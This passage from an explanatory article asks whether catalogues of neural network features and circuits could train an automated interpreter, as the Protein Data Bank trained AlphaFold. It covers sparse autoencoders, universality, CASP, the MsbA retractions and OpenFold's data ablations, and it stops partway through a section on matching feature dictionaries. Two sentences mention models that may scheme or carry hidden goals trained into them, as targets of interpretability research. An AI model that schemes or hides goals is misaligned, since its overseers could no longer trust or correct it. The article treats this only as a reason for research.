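# Where the comparison between cataloguing proteins and cataloguing neural network features breaks down

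## What is the comparison between protein structures and neural network features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. In recent years its researchers have published large catalogues of "features", which are patterns inside a network that seem to stand for recognisable things such as city names. They have also published a much smaller number of "circuits", which are accounts of how parts of a network work together on a task. Structural biology has an older catalogue, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). AlphaFold, an AI system, learned from its examples to predict the shapes of proteins. The comparison suggests that enough labelled features and circuits could similarly train a system that interprets neural networks automatically.

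### Proteins, the PDB and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty common kinds. Their order is the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters. In the cell, the chain usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, its structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading a sequence is easy, but working out a structure in the laboratory can take months.

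The PDB is the public archive of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It dates from 1971 and held 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*. Two techniques produced nearly all the structures deposited in 2025. X-ray crystallography, which infers the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, produced 53.1%, and three-dimensional electron microscopy produced 45.3%, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

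AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures determined in laboratories and from extra examples it generated itself. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box*.

### Features, labels and circuits

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. An activation is the list it computes at one layer for one piece of input. Training adjusts a separate set of numbers, the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input.

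Each position in an activation corresponds to a neuron, and much early work tried to identify what individual neurons respond to. This often failed because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated subjects. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each of them over many neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

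Researchers therefore look for features in the activation as a whole. They usually define a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons that represents something, such as "city names". The more of the pattern an activation contains, the more active the feature is. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as correlated with what it represents, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the network's behaviour in the matching way.

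The main tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations from one place in the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $c$, with one entry for each feature:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Here $M$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, each multiplied by its entry in $c$:

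$$\hat{x} = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a constant, $\lambda$, times the sum of the entries of $c$. It makes $c$ sparse by pushing most of its entries to zero.

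As a toy example, suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of $M$ be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the offsets be −1, −2 and −0.5. For the activation (3, 4), multiplying by $M$ gives −1, 1 and 5, and adding the offsets gives −2, −1 and 4.5. After ReLU, $c$ is (0, 0, 4.5), so only the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) is active. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which is close to (3, 4). The squared error is 0.25 and, with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.9, for a total of 1.15.

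The other two features could have rebuilt (3, 4) exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1). The error would be zero, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is worse overall. So even this two-number activation can be broken down into features in more than one way, and the choice depends partly on a penalty that the researchers set.

A feature dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE learns for one place in one network. Dictionaries usually have several times more features than the activations have dimensions, and the largest contain millions. Several groups have released dictionaries for openly available models. For example, Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the entire Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). Anyone can browse many of the published dictionaries on the website Neuronpedia.

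An SAE produces directions and numbers but no labels. To label a feature, a program typically collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and a language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

A circuit is a set of network components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. The components may be features or larger parts of the network, such as attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. In the best-known example, the task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability in a small language model to a group of attention heads and described what each kind does: some detect a repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. A labelled circuit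 is one in which every component has a described role.

### The argument

Nobody appears to have published a version of this argument based on the PDB or AlphaFold, so it has no standard wording. Its strongest form is roughly as follows.

For decades structural biologists worked out protein structures one at a time. Each structure answered a question about one molecule, and few of the people who deposited them were trying to build a training set. Nobody could write down a practical rule for getting from sequence to structure. But the entries were public, numerous and in a common format, and a learning system extracted such a rule from them and applied it to proteins that no laboratory had examined. Interpretability researchers are now at the earlier stage, studying networks one at a time, and a label or circuit from one network may be of little use for the next. But the labels and circuits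 are also worked examples of how to get from raw numbers to an explanation, and a system that learned from enough of them might explain a new network in minutes.

Cataloguing network features has some advantages over cataloguing proteins. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, whereas a crystallographer must first crystallize the protein. And because language models write the labels, the catalogue can grow through computing alone.

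The intended correspondence looks like this:

| Role in the argument | Proteins | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor receives | Amino-acid sequence | Weights or activations |
| What it must produce | Three-dimensional structure | Feature label or circuit |
| How people first obtain answers | Laboratory experiment | SAE and labelling by a language model; circuit analysis |
| The catalogue | PDB | Published feature dictionaries and labelled circuits |
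| The trained predictor | AlphaFold | Automated interpreter |

The counterpart of a protein sequence could be either a network's activations or its weights. An interpreter that receives activations explains what the network represents at one moment, for one input, while one that receives weights would have to explain what the network does on any input. The weights are also a much larger input, since a typical protein sequence has a few hundred letters and the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights.

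"Automated interpreter" also covers more than one kind of system. Researchers train an explainer model to describe another network, the target model, usually from the target's activations. An interpretability agent is a language model that plans and runs its own experiments on a network to explain it. General-purpose models can already do this to some extent without a special catalogue. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that models such as Claude and Gemini carry out interpretability research when instructed, and that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

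### Five conditions

The PDB was useful for training because of more than its size. For the same argument to apply to a catalogue of features and circuits, the catalogue would need to share five properties with the PDB.

1. The catalogued objects stay the same. Two laboratories that study the same protein under similar conditions should arrive at nearly the same structure, and a sound entry from the 1980s is still a valid example today. The equivalent test for features is to train an SAE again with a different random seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights, and see whether the same features come back.

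2. Independent means check the entries. A crystallographer's X-ray pattern does not depend on what anyone predicted about the protein. It provides a ground truth, meaning an answer established by some means other than the method under test. A feature label is often just one language model's reading of some examples. Researchers can get closer to a ground truth with known-mechanism networks, which they compile or train so that they know the algorithm inside beforehand.

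3. One rule links input to answer across all entries. The same physics folds every protein, so what a system learns from one bears on the next. Whether anything similar holds for networks is the question of universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find less support for the strong form, and warn that if only the weak one holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

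4. There are enough entries. Feature labels pass easily on numbers, since a single large dictionary can have more items than the whole PDB. Labelled circuits are scarce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) takes its replication tasks from published analyses of small, specific skills, such as completing acronyms, comparing years and checking whether brackets balance.

5. Predictions can be tested blind. Every two years since 1994, research teams have entered their methods in a competition called CASP, in which, as NIGMS, a US government institute for biomedical research, explains, impartial evaluators compare predicted structures with laboratory ones. UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* adds the important detail that the laboratory structures are recent and still unpublished, so nobody can tune a method to the answers. An equivalent for networks would require explanations that someone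 has already established and kept back.

If features change from one training run to the next, or if every network encodes things in its own way, there may be no general relation to learn, and more data would not help. Without independent checks and blind tests, a system trained on the catalogue might learn only how language models tend to describe features, and its developers would struggle to notice. A shortage of entries is probably the least serious problem, since more labour and computing power can fix it.

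### Comparisons with biology in print

Papers that involve both interpretability and proteins usually use interpretability to study proteins rather than compare the two. *InterPLM* (2024), for instance, uses SAEs to find features in protein language models.

The nearest published comparison is with the Human Genome Project, which produced the first sequence of the human genome between 1990 and 2003. It appears in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a July 2025 Sequoia Capital interview with Eric Ho, the chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire. Roelof Botha, one of the hosts, raised it by saying that Ho's plans sounded like a parallel to the project "in some sense", and Ho agreed: "We think about that analogy a lot." Botha had in mind a progression from reading DNA, to understanding it, to editing it with tools such as CRISPR. Neither suggested using the catalogue to train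 a predictor, so the exchange lends little direct support to the argument from the PDB.

Another of Ho's answers weakens the comparison. Asked whether researchers would ever confidently understand a network's features and circuits, Ho said yes, in 2028, but added that the answer might not look like features and circuits at all and could require rethinking a model's basic units of computation. Structural biology never had to replace atoms as the units of its entries. If interpretability replaces its units, today's dictionaries could become obsolete as training data, no matter how many there are.

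In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, Ho likens interpretability tools to the microscope and argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists work with imperfect measurements, while researchers have "perfect access" to an AI system and can repeat experiments on it without limit. This access makes measurement much easier, but the difficulty with a network is interpreting the measurements. Proteins are hard to measure, but a good measurement provides most of the answer.

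*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argued for patience using an earlier comparison with biology. Natural selection had no more reason than neural network training does to produce something people could understand, but scientists built disciplines around cells, genes and brains instead of declaring them uninterpretable, and they learned enough to intervene. The paper predicts that networks will need a comparable effort. That may well be right, but decades of biology produced many forms of understanding, and only some were catalogues that a machine could learn from.

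### Why it matters for interpretability research

The argument bears on a current dispute about whether to keep cataloguing at all. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that the goal should be to understand fully how neural networks work. One reason is that behaviour alone is often not enough to decide between rival explanations, for instance when a model may be scheming. Another is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so researchers should want knowledge that will still apply to them.

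Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. The team does this by training new models in which most weights are zero, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes such models as so expensive that the method is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier systems directly. Gao also writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

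Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes the pragmatic position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had pursued full reverse engineering and was disappointed by the progress, including its own. It now prefers problems where success can be measured on a concrete task, such as uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. This preference changed its view of SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, and later concluded that this work had taught it little about what SAEs were useful for. SAEs helped find unexpected things inside models. But the team had also predicted that detectors built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't, so it made SAE research a lower priority.

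If the argument from the PDB is sound, that verdict could be too harsh. A feature dictionary that doesn't help with any current task might still be valuable as training data, much as a structure deposited in 1985 later helped train AlphaFold. The pragmatic team can reasonably reply that it wants research to pay off within about ten years, and the PDB was roughly fifty years old when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Individual protein structures were also useful to biologists in the meantime, so nobody had to justify the archive by pointing to a predictor that did not yet exist.

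A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that people cannot fully understand a large network because no one could hold all its detail in mind. A trained interpreter might hold that detail for them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, proposes something close to this in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He would train AI assistants to be superhuman at the narrow job of understanding a given model. These assistants would have the role that AlphaFold has for proteins, but they would learn from tasks such as predicting a model's output from its activations, rather than from a catalogue of labels. A computer can generate examples of these tasks without anyone labelling a feature first.

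## Why could a catalogue of protein structures train AlphaFold?

Each of AlphaFold's training examples paired a protein's sequence with its structure. Such pairs are useful for training only if a sequence reliably leads to one structure. Biologists had good evidence of this decades before anyone trained a neural network on the PDB.

### The sequence determines the structure

The classic evidence comes from ribonuclease, a small enzyme that cuts up RNA. The version from cow pancreas is a chain of 124 amino acids. Four chemical bridges, called disulfide bonds, hold distant parts of the chain together. Each bridge joins two of the chain's eight cysteines, a kind of amino acid. Eight cysteines can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, but the working enzyme has only one of these pairings.

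Christian Anfinsen (1973), in *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, described how biochemists unfolded this enzyme in concentrated urea and broke all four bridges. When they removed the chemicals, the chain folded up again with the right bridges. In another experiment, Anfinsen's group let the bridges re-form while urea still kept the chain unfolded. This produced "scrambled" ribonuclease, a mixture of many or all of the 105 pairings, with about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. The group then removed the urea and added a little of a chemical that lets bridges break and re-form. The mixture turned into a single product that they could not distinguish from the natural enzyme, even though nothing in the test tube except the chain could have specified the right shape.

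Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis holds that a protein's native structure, the one it has under normal conditions in the body, is the arrangement in which the protein and its surroundings together have the lowest free energy. At a fixed temperature and pressure, physical systems tend towards the state with the lowest free energy. The sequence therefore determines the structure in a given environment.

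Textbooks often make the refolding sound easier than it is. Gambardella, Notari and colleagues (2022), in *The Anfinsen Dogma*, repeated the experiments and found that ribonuclease left to re-form its bridges in air never recovered more than about half its activity. It recovered fully only when they added a mixture that let wrong bridges break. They suspect that the original samples contained traces of a chemical with the same effect. A protein can evidently get stuck in a wrong shape, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, which they leave intact.

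A protein's sequence determines its structure, but the structure is hard to calculate from the sequence. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a review by structural biologists, cites an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years to find its structure by trying shapes at random. Real proteins of this size usually fold within seconds. Physical simulations could fold only small proteins, of about 10 to 80 amino acids.

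### Evolution keeps reusing the same folds

Evolution also changes protein sequences over millions of years, and their structures more slowly still. Anfinsen noted that many amino acids on a protein's surface can change without affecting how it folds, while those packed into its core mostly have to stay the same or be replaced by similar ones. Two proteins with about 30% of their amino acids in common almost certainly have the same overall shape. Some members of the globin family, which includes the oxygen carrier in blood, have the same shape with less than 15% in common. A single structure is therefore a lasting guide to thousands of related proteins. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months.

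A protein's fold is the overall arrangement of its main structural elements. Large proteins often consist of several compact units, called domains, each with its own fold. In 1992 the biologist Cyrus Chothia estimated how many folds exist, and *How Many Protein-Protein Interactions Types Exist in Nature?* retells his calculation. The PDB then held 887 structures, which fell into 120 folds. About a quarter of the sequences in the main protein databank were related to proteins with one of these folds, which suggested 120 × 4 = 480 folds in the whole databank. The databank seemed to represent about a third of the sequences in genomes, which gave 480 × 3 = 1,440 folds. The title of Chothia's paper used the round figure of one thousand.

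Later counts were of the same order of magnitude, although they depend on who does the classifying. In 2007 the protein structure databases SCOP and CATH recognised 1,283 and 1,084 folds respectively in largely the same proteins, according to *Systematic comparison of SCOP and CATH*. Finer groupings give higher numbers. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* (2025) counts up to 7,000 groups among experimentally determined structures, using groupings such as CATH's "superfamilies", whose members share an ancestor.

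New folds had become rare long before AlphaFold. *The CATH Hierarchy Revisited* (2009) found that only about 1% of the distinct structures that conventional laboratories solved in 2004 had a new fold. Domains are also spread very unevenly among the known folds. *The history of the CATH structural classification of protein domains* reports that ten folds accounted for nearly half of all domains in the 1994 data.

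*Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains* (Lau, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, based on the public database of AlphaFold predictions. It found nearly 365 million domains, 80% of which resembled known superfamilies, and about 7,000 possible new folds. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a system trained on known folds may be biased towards predicting them. But Chothia's estimate and the scarcity of new folds in 2004 both predate AlphaFold, and they support the same conclusion.

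Proteins share a limited set of folds, which made the learning problem much easier. A protein that no laboratory had examined was still likely to have a fold already in the PDB, so a system trained on the archive rarely had to predict a wholly unfamiliar one.

### How experiments check an entry

A PDB entry lists atoms and their positions, but no instrument records those positions directly. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal from a huge number of copies of the protein. They usually cool it to about 100 kelvin (−173 °C), to limit radiation damage, and rotate it in an X-ray beam while a detector records a pattern of bright spots. The spots are related to the density of electrons in the crystal by a standard formula:

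$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_h |F(h)| \cos\big(2\pi\, h \cdot x - \varphi(h)\big)$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the electron density at the point $x$, $V$ is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and $h$ labels the spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave with amplitude (height) $|F(h)|$ and phase (offset) $\varphi(h)$. The brightness of a spot reveals the amplitude but not the phase, so researchers have to get the phases some other way. According to the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, the great majority of new structures are solved by molecular replacement, which starts from a known structure of a related protein.

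With amplitudes and phases, the researchers can calculate a map of the electron density and build a model of the atoms into it. They then work out which amplitudes the model would produce, compare these with the measured ones, and adjust the model to improve the match. The usual measure of the mismatch is the R-factor:

$$R = \frac{\sum_h \big|\,|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(h)| - k\,|F_{\mathrm{calc}}(h)|\,\big|}{\sum_h |F_{\mathrm{obs}}(h)|}$$

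$F_{\mathrm{obs}}$ stands for the measured values, $F_{\mathrm{calc}}$ for those calculated from the model, and $k$ puts the two on the same scale.

A low R-factor can be misleading, because a model of a protein has thousands of adjustable coordinates and with enough adjustment will start to fit the noise in the data. In 1992 the crystallographer Axel Brünger proposed a remedy, the free R-value. Before fitting begins, researchers set aside a random sample of the spots, typically 5% to 10%, and never use it to adjust the model. The free R-value, $R_{\mathrm{free}}$, is the R-factor calculated from only this sample.

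As a toy example, suppose that $k$ is 1 and that four spots used in the fit have measured amplitudes of 100, 80, 60 and 40. The model gives 95, 84, 57 and 42. The differences add up to 14 and the measured amplitudes to 280, so $R$ is 5%. Two spots kept out of the fit have measured amplitudes of 70 and 50, for which the model gives 49 and 65. These differences add up to 36 and the measured amplitudes to 120, so $R_{\mathrm{free}}$ is 30%. A gap this large would suggest that the model had mostly been fitted to noise. In a sound structure, $R_{\mathrm{free}}$ is usually only a few percentage points higher than $R$.

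In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and photograph them with an electron beam. Each image is extremely noisy and shows the protein from one angle, so a computer combines hundreds of thousands of them into a three-dimensional density map. To check the map, researchers commonly split the images into two halves and compare the resulting maps. They then fit an atomic model into the density. Some regions of the map are too blurred to show where the atoms are.

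### An error that the fitting statistics missed

These checks are good but not infallible, as a well-known set of retractions showed. From 2001 Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California published structures of two bacterial proteins that move molecules across cell membranes: MsbA, which transports lipids, and EmrE, which pumps out drugs. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published the structure of Sav1866, a relative of MsbA from another bacterium. The structures of Sav1866 and MsbA should have looked alike but did not.

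Chang's group traced the problem to its own program for processing the X-ray data. The program had swapped two sets of measurements, which reversed the sign of a small difference that the group used to work out the phases. In the density formula above, reversing the sign of every phase turns $\rho(x)$ into its mirror image, $\rho(-x)$, so the group had built its models into mirror-image maps. The data were too coarse for this to be obvious, and the chain in the models followed the wrong path through the membrane. In December 2006 the group retracted three papers in *Science*, and the error led to five retractions in all.

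The group explained in its retraction notice that its refinement method, which fitted several copies of the model at once, had still given reasonable statistics for the wrong structures. The project's own statistics were therefore not enough to expose the mistake. Another laboratory exposed it five years after the first of the papers appeared, by determining a structure from different data. This was possible because MsbA has a real shape that others could investigate independently. It is much less clear whether anything similar could expose a wrong feature label.

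### The blind contest

CASP tested prediction methods in a blind contest, usually giving teams three weeks to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The organisers chose demanding targets, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, so a typical CASP protein was harder to predict than a random new entry in the PDB. Some targets had relatives of known structure that teams could use as templates, while others had no detectable ones. Progress on the difficult targets was slow until the late 2010s.

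A common way to score a prediction is to lay it over the laboratory structure as closely as possible and measure how far apart the matching atoms are:

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the predicted and measured positions of one particular carbon atom in the $i$-th amino acid. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this measure that covers the 95% of amino acids that match best. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms over 87 domains, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

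The contest even exposed mistakes in the experiments. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, recounts that two laboratories realised they had misread their own data when they compared it with the predictions. A third had failed for two years to get a structure from its crystals, but succeeded in an afternoon once it had a prediction to start from.

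A contest with 87 domains is a small test, so Jumper and colleagues also scored AlphaFold on structures that entered the PDB after its training data ended. On 3,144 protein chains without a close template in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. This second test took little extra work because laboratories keep adding structures to the archive and every entry has a date, so anyone can train a system on entries up to a chosen date and test it on later ones.

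### What AlphaFold learned from

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018. The archive held about 140,000 structures that year, a little over half of its present size. Many entries are near-duplicates because biologists repeatedly study medically important proteins. To compensate, DeepMind grouped proteins that shared at least 40% of their sequence and sampled each member of a large group less often.

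AlphaFold drew on databases of protein sequences as well as the PDB. Before it predicts a structure, standard software searches these databases for related sequences, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up so that corresponding amino acids share a column. One of the databases covered about 2.2 billion sequences. Nobody had determined a structure for most of these proteins, but their sequences contain evidence about shape.

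The evidence comes from coevolution. Suppose that the 12th and 47th amino acids of a protein touch in the folded structure, and that one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses one of the charges makes the two repel each other and may spoil the fold. Organisms with this mutation tend to die out unless a second mutation reverses the other charge. Across thousands of related sequences, the amino acids at the two positions therefore change together, which suggests that the positions are close in space. This inference can be wrong, because two positions that don't touch can also change together if each touches a third.

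AlphaFold takes as input the aligned sequences and any known structures of related proteins. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for the pairs of positions in the protein, and it repeatedly uses each table to update the other. The updates to the table of pairs work on triangles of positions, because the distances between any three points constrain one another. A final stage turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. During training, DeepMind compared these coordinates with the structure in the PDB and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

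AlphaFold relies heavily on related sequences. Jumper and colleagues report that its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* argues that the AlphaFold models have mostly learned the genealogy of proteins and much less of the physics. This may understate what AlphaFold learned, since the essay also describes how well it works on artificial proteins, which have no evolutionary history. But for natural proteins, the PDB provided known structures to learn from, and billions of unlabelled sequences provided much of the evidence for predicting new ones. For the comparison with neural networks to hold, an automated interpreter may need a similar source of evidence as well as a catalogue of known features.

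DeepMind also had AlphaFold produce some of its own training data. A first version of the network, trained on the PDB, predicted structures for 355,993 sequences that mostly had no experimental structure. DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. DeepMind cropped the proteins and left out some of the aligned sequences so that the new network had to predict the same structures from less evidence. This improved accuracy considerably, although Jumper and colleagues say that the PDB alone was enough for high accuracy.

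Training a system on its own output can entrench its mistakes. AlphaFold's confidence scores offered some protection, because the network had learned to estimate its errors by comparing its predictions with laboratory structures. On 10,795 newer protein chains, its confidence and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.76. The method worked because a large set of laboratory structures already existed.

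### How many structures it needed

DeepMind did not release the code for training AlphaFold 2, so other researchers rebuilt it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, matched AlphaFold's accuracy with their version. They then drew random samples of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains from the original training set of about 132,000 distinct protein chains, and trained a new network on each sample without any self-generated examples.

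They measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby parts of a protein. With 10,000 chains, the network did almost as well as with the full set, and its accuracy declined gradually below that. With 1,000 chains, it still scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

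In another experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole types of structure from the training data. They used CATH's "topologies", which correspond to folds. Their data contained 1,385 topologies, of which they set aside 100 for testing and trained networks on all or some of the rest. The table shows how the networks from both experiments scored on recently solved proteins.

| Training data | lDDT score |
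|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 chains | 0.83 |
| 10,000 random chains | just over 0.81 |
| 1,000 random chains | 0.64 |
| All topologies except the 100 set aside | 0.806 |
| 50% of the remaining topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% of them, about 6,400 chains | 0.678 |
| 5% of them, about 2,000 chains | 0.567 |

Variety mattered more than quantity, since the network trained on 2,000 chains from a few topologies did worse than the one trained on 1,000 random chains. But even networks trained on a narrow selection learned a good deal about folds they had never seen. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single structural elements, which recur across very different folds.

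These short training runs stopped at around 7,000 steps, before the networks had learned some of the rarer structural elements. A fully trained OpenFold scored about 0.90. The small training sets also came with full alignments of related sequences, which contain a lot of information about structure on their own. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore caution that nobody has shown the design to work on problems without coevolution.

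These results suggest that the size of the PDB was not what made AlphaFold possible. A network could learn much of the task from a few thousand varied, accurate examples when its design suited the problem and its input already contained most of the necessary information. The results are therefore not evidence that a thousand labelled circuits would be enough to train an automated interpreter.

### Where proteins depart from the simple picture

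The idea that each protein sequence has one structure is a simplification. Many proteins contain long stretches that never settle into a fixed shape, and some have no fixed shape at all. These proteins, which biologists call intrinsically disordered, rarely form crystals, so the PDB underrepresents them. Other proteins, such as those that viruses use to fuse with a cell's membrane, have functions that depend on not being in their lowest-energy state.

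This affects what AlphaFold predicts. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* argues that methods trained on the PDB are best understood as predicting the structure a protein has under conditions where it is likely to crystallise. Jumper and colleagues similarly describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. What a model learns from a catalogue depends on the habits of the people who compiled it, including what they chose to study. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that before AlphaFold, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

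Fold-switching proteins are a sharper exception. They have a definite structure, but a signal in the cell can cause them to rearrange into a different one, so one sequence has two correct structures. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. To find out whether it had learned a general rule, researchers retrained its network on a version of the PDB that left out the alternative shapes. The retrained model, CFold, predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026). However, its successes involved small and moderate changes, and it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second structure it had not seen. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, likewise trace some of AlphaFold's apparent successes to structures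 in its training data. AlphaFold seems to rely much more on memorization when a sequence has more than one structure.

The entries are also less accurate than the phrase "ground truth" implies. In *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, David Wych stresses that AlphaFold was trained on models fitted to experimental data rather than on the data themselves. Wych, who has worked in crystallography, puts the average R-factor across the PDB at about 25% and concludes that the models are 25% off. This overstates their error, because the R-factor measures disagreement between measured and calculated diffraction amplitudes, and a model can have an R-factor of 20% while most of its atoms are within a fraction of an ångström of their true positions. Wych's stronger point is that much of the mismatch arises because the models leave out much of the surrounding water and show one frozen shape, whereas real proteins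 are warm and moving.

Because the measurements exist separately from the models, researchers can also compare AlphaFold's predictions with the measurements. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues did this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). They calculated 102 density maps from X-ray data without using the models in the PDB, so those models could not bias the maps. The PDB models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Some parts that AlphaFold had predicted with very high confidence were in the wrong place.

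Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution rather than in crystals. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (2022) compared AlphaFold's predictions and crystal structures of the same small proteins with NMR data. In about half the cases, the predictions fitted the data slightly better than the crystal structures did. AlphaFold had learned mostly from crystal structures, so memorising them would not easily explain this result.

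### What AlphaFold did to the catalogue

Since 2021, AlphaFold has influenced which structures enter the archive. Mohnen and Gans studied 530,495 proteins, fewer than 5% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, then tested whether laboratories changed their work more on well-predicted proteins than on poorly predicted ones after the release. Well-predicted proteins also differ in other ways, such as how many known relatives they have, so the analysis allowed proteins that differ in these ways to follow separate trends. It cannot rule out every other explanation, but it is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

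For a protein that AlphaFold predicts well along its whole length, the number of new PDB structures rose by 41%. The number rose by 64% for proteins already in the archive but did not rise for proteins new to it. Laboratories deposited more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer structures with new folds.

Later systems need some of this, since AlphaFold is known to be weak at predicting alternative shapes. But Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory has little reason to solve an obscure protein's structure just to improve a future predictor. The same could happen in interpretability if a partly successful automated interpreter drew researchers towards the networks it already explained well.

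Funders can pay directly for breadth, as they did in structural biology. From 2000 to 2017, the Protein Structure Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, picked targets from large protein families that had no known structure. In 2004, about 3% of the distinct structures from projects of this kind had a new fold, three times the rate for conventional laboratories. The work was slow and expensive. Fewer than 3% of the initiative's chosen targets reached the PDB, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

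## Does one network give the same features twice?

Another laboratory could expose the errors in Geoffrey Chang's protein structures because a protein's shape does not depend on who studies it. The equivalent check for a feature dictionary is to retrain the SAE, changing only the random seed, and compare the two dictionaries.

### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. To pair them up, researchers compare their directions, usually by cosine similarity:

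$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

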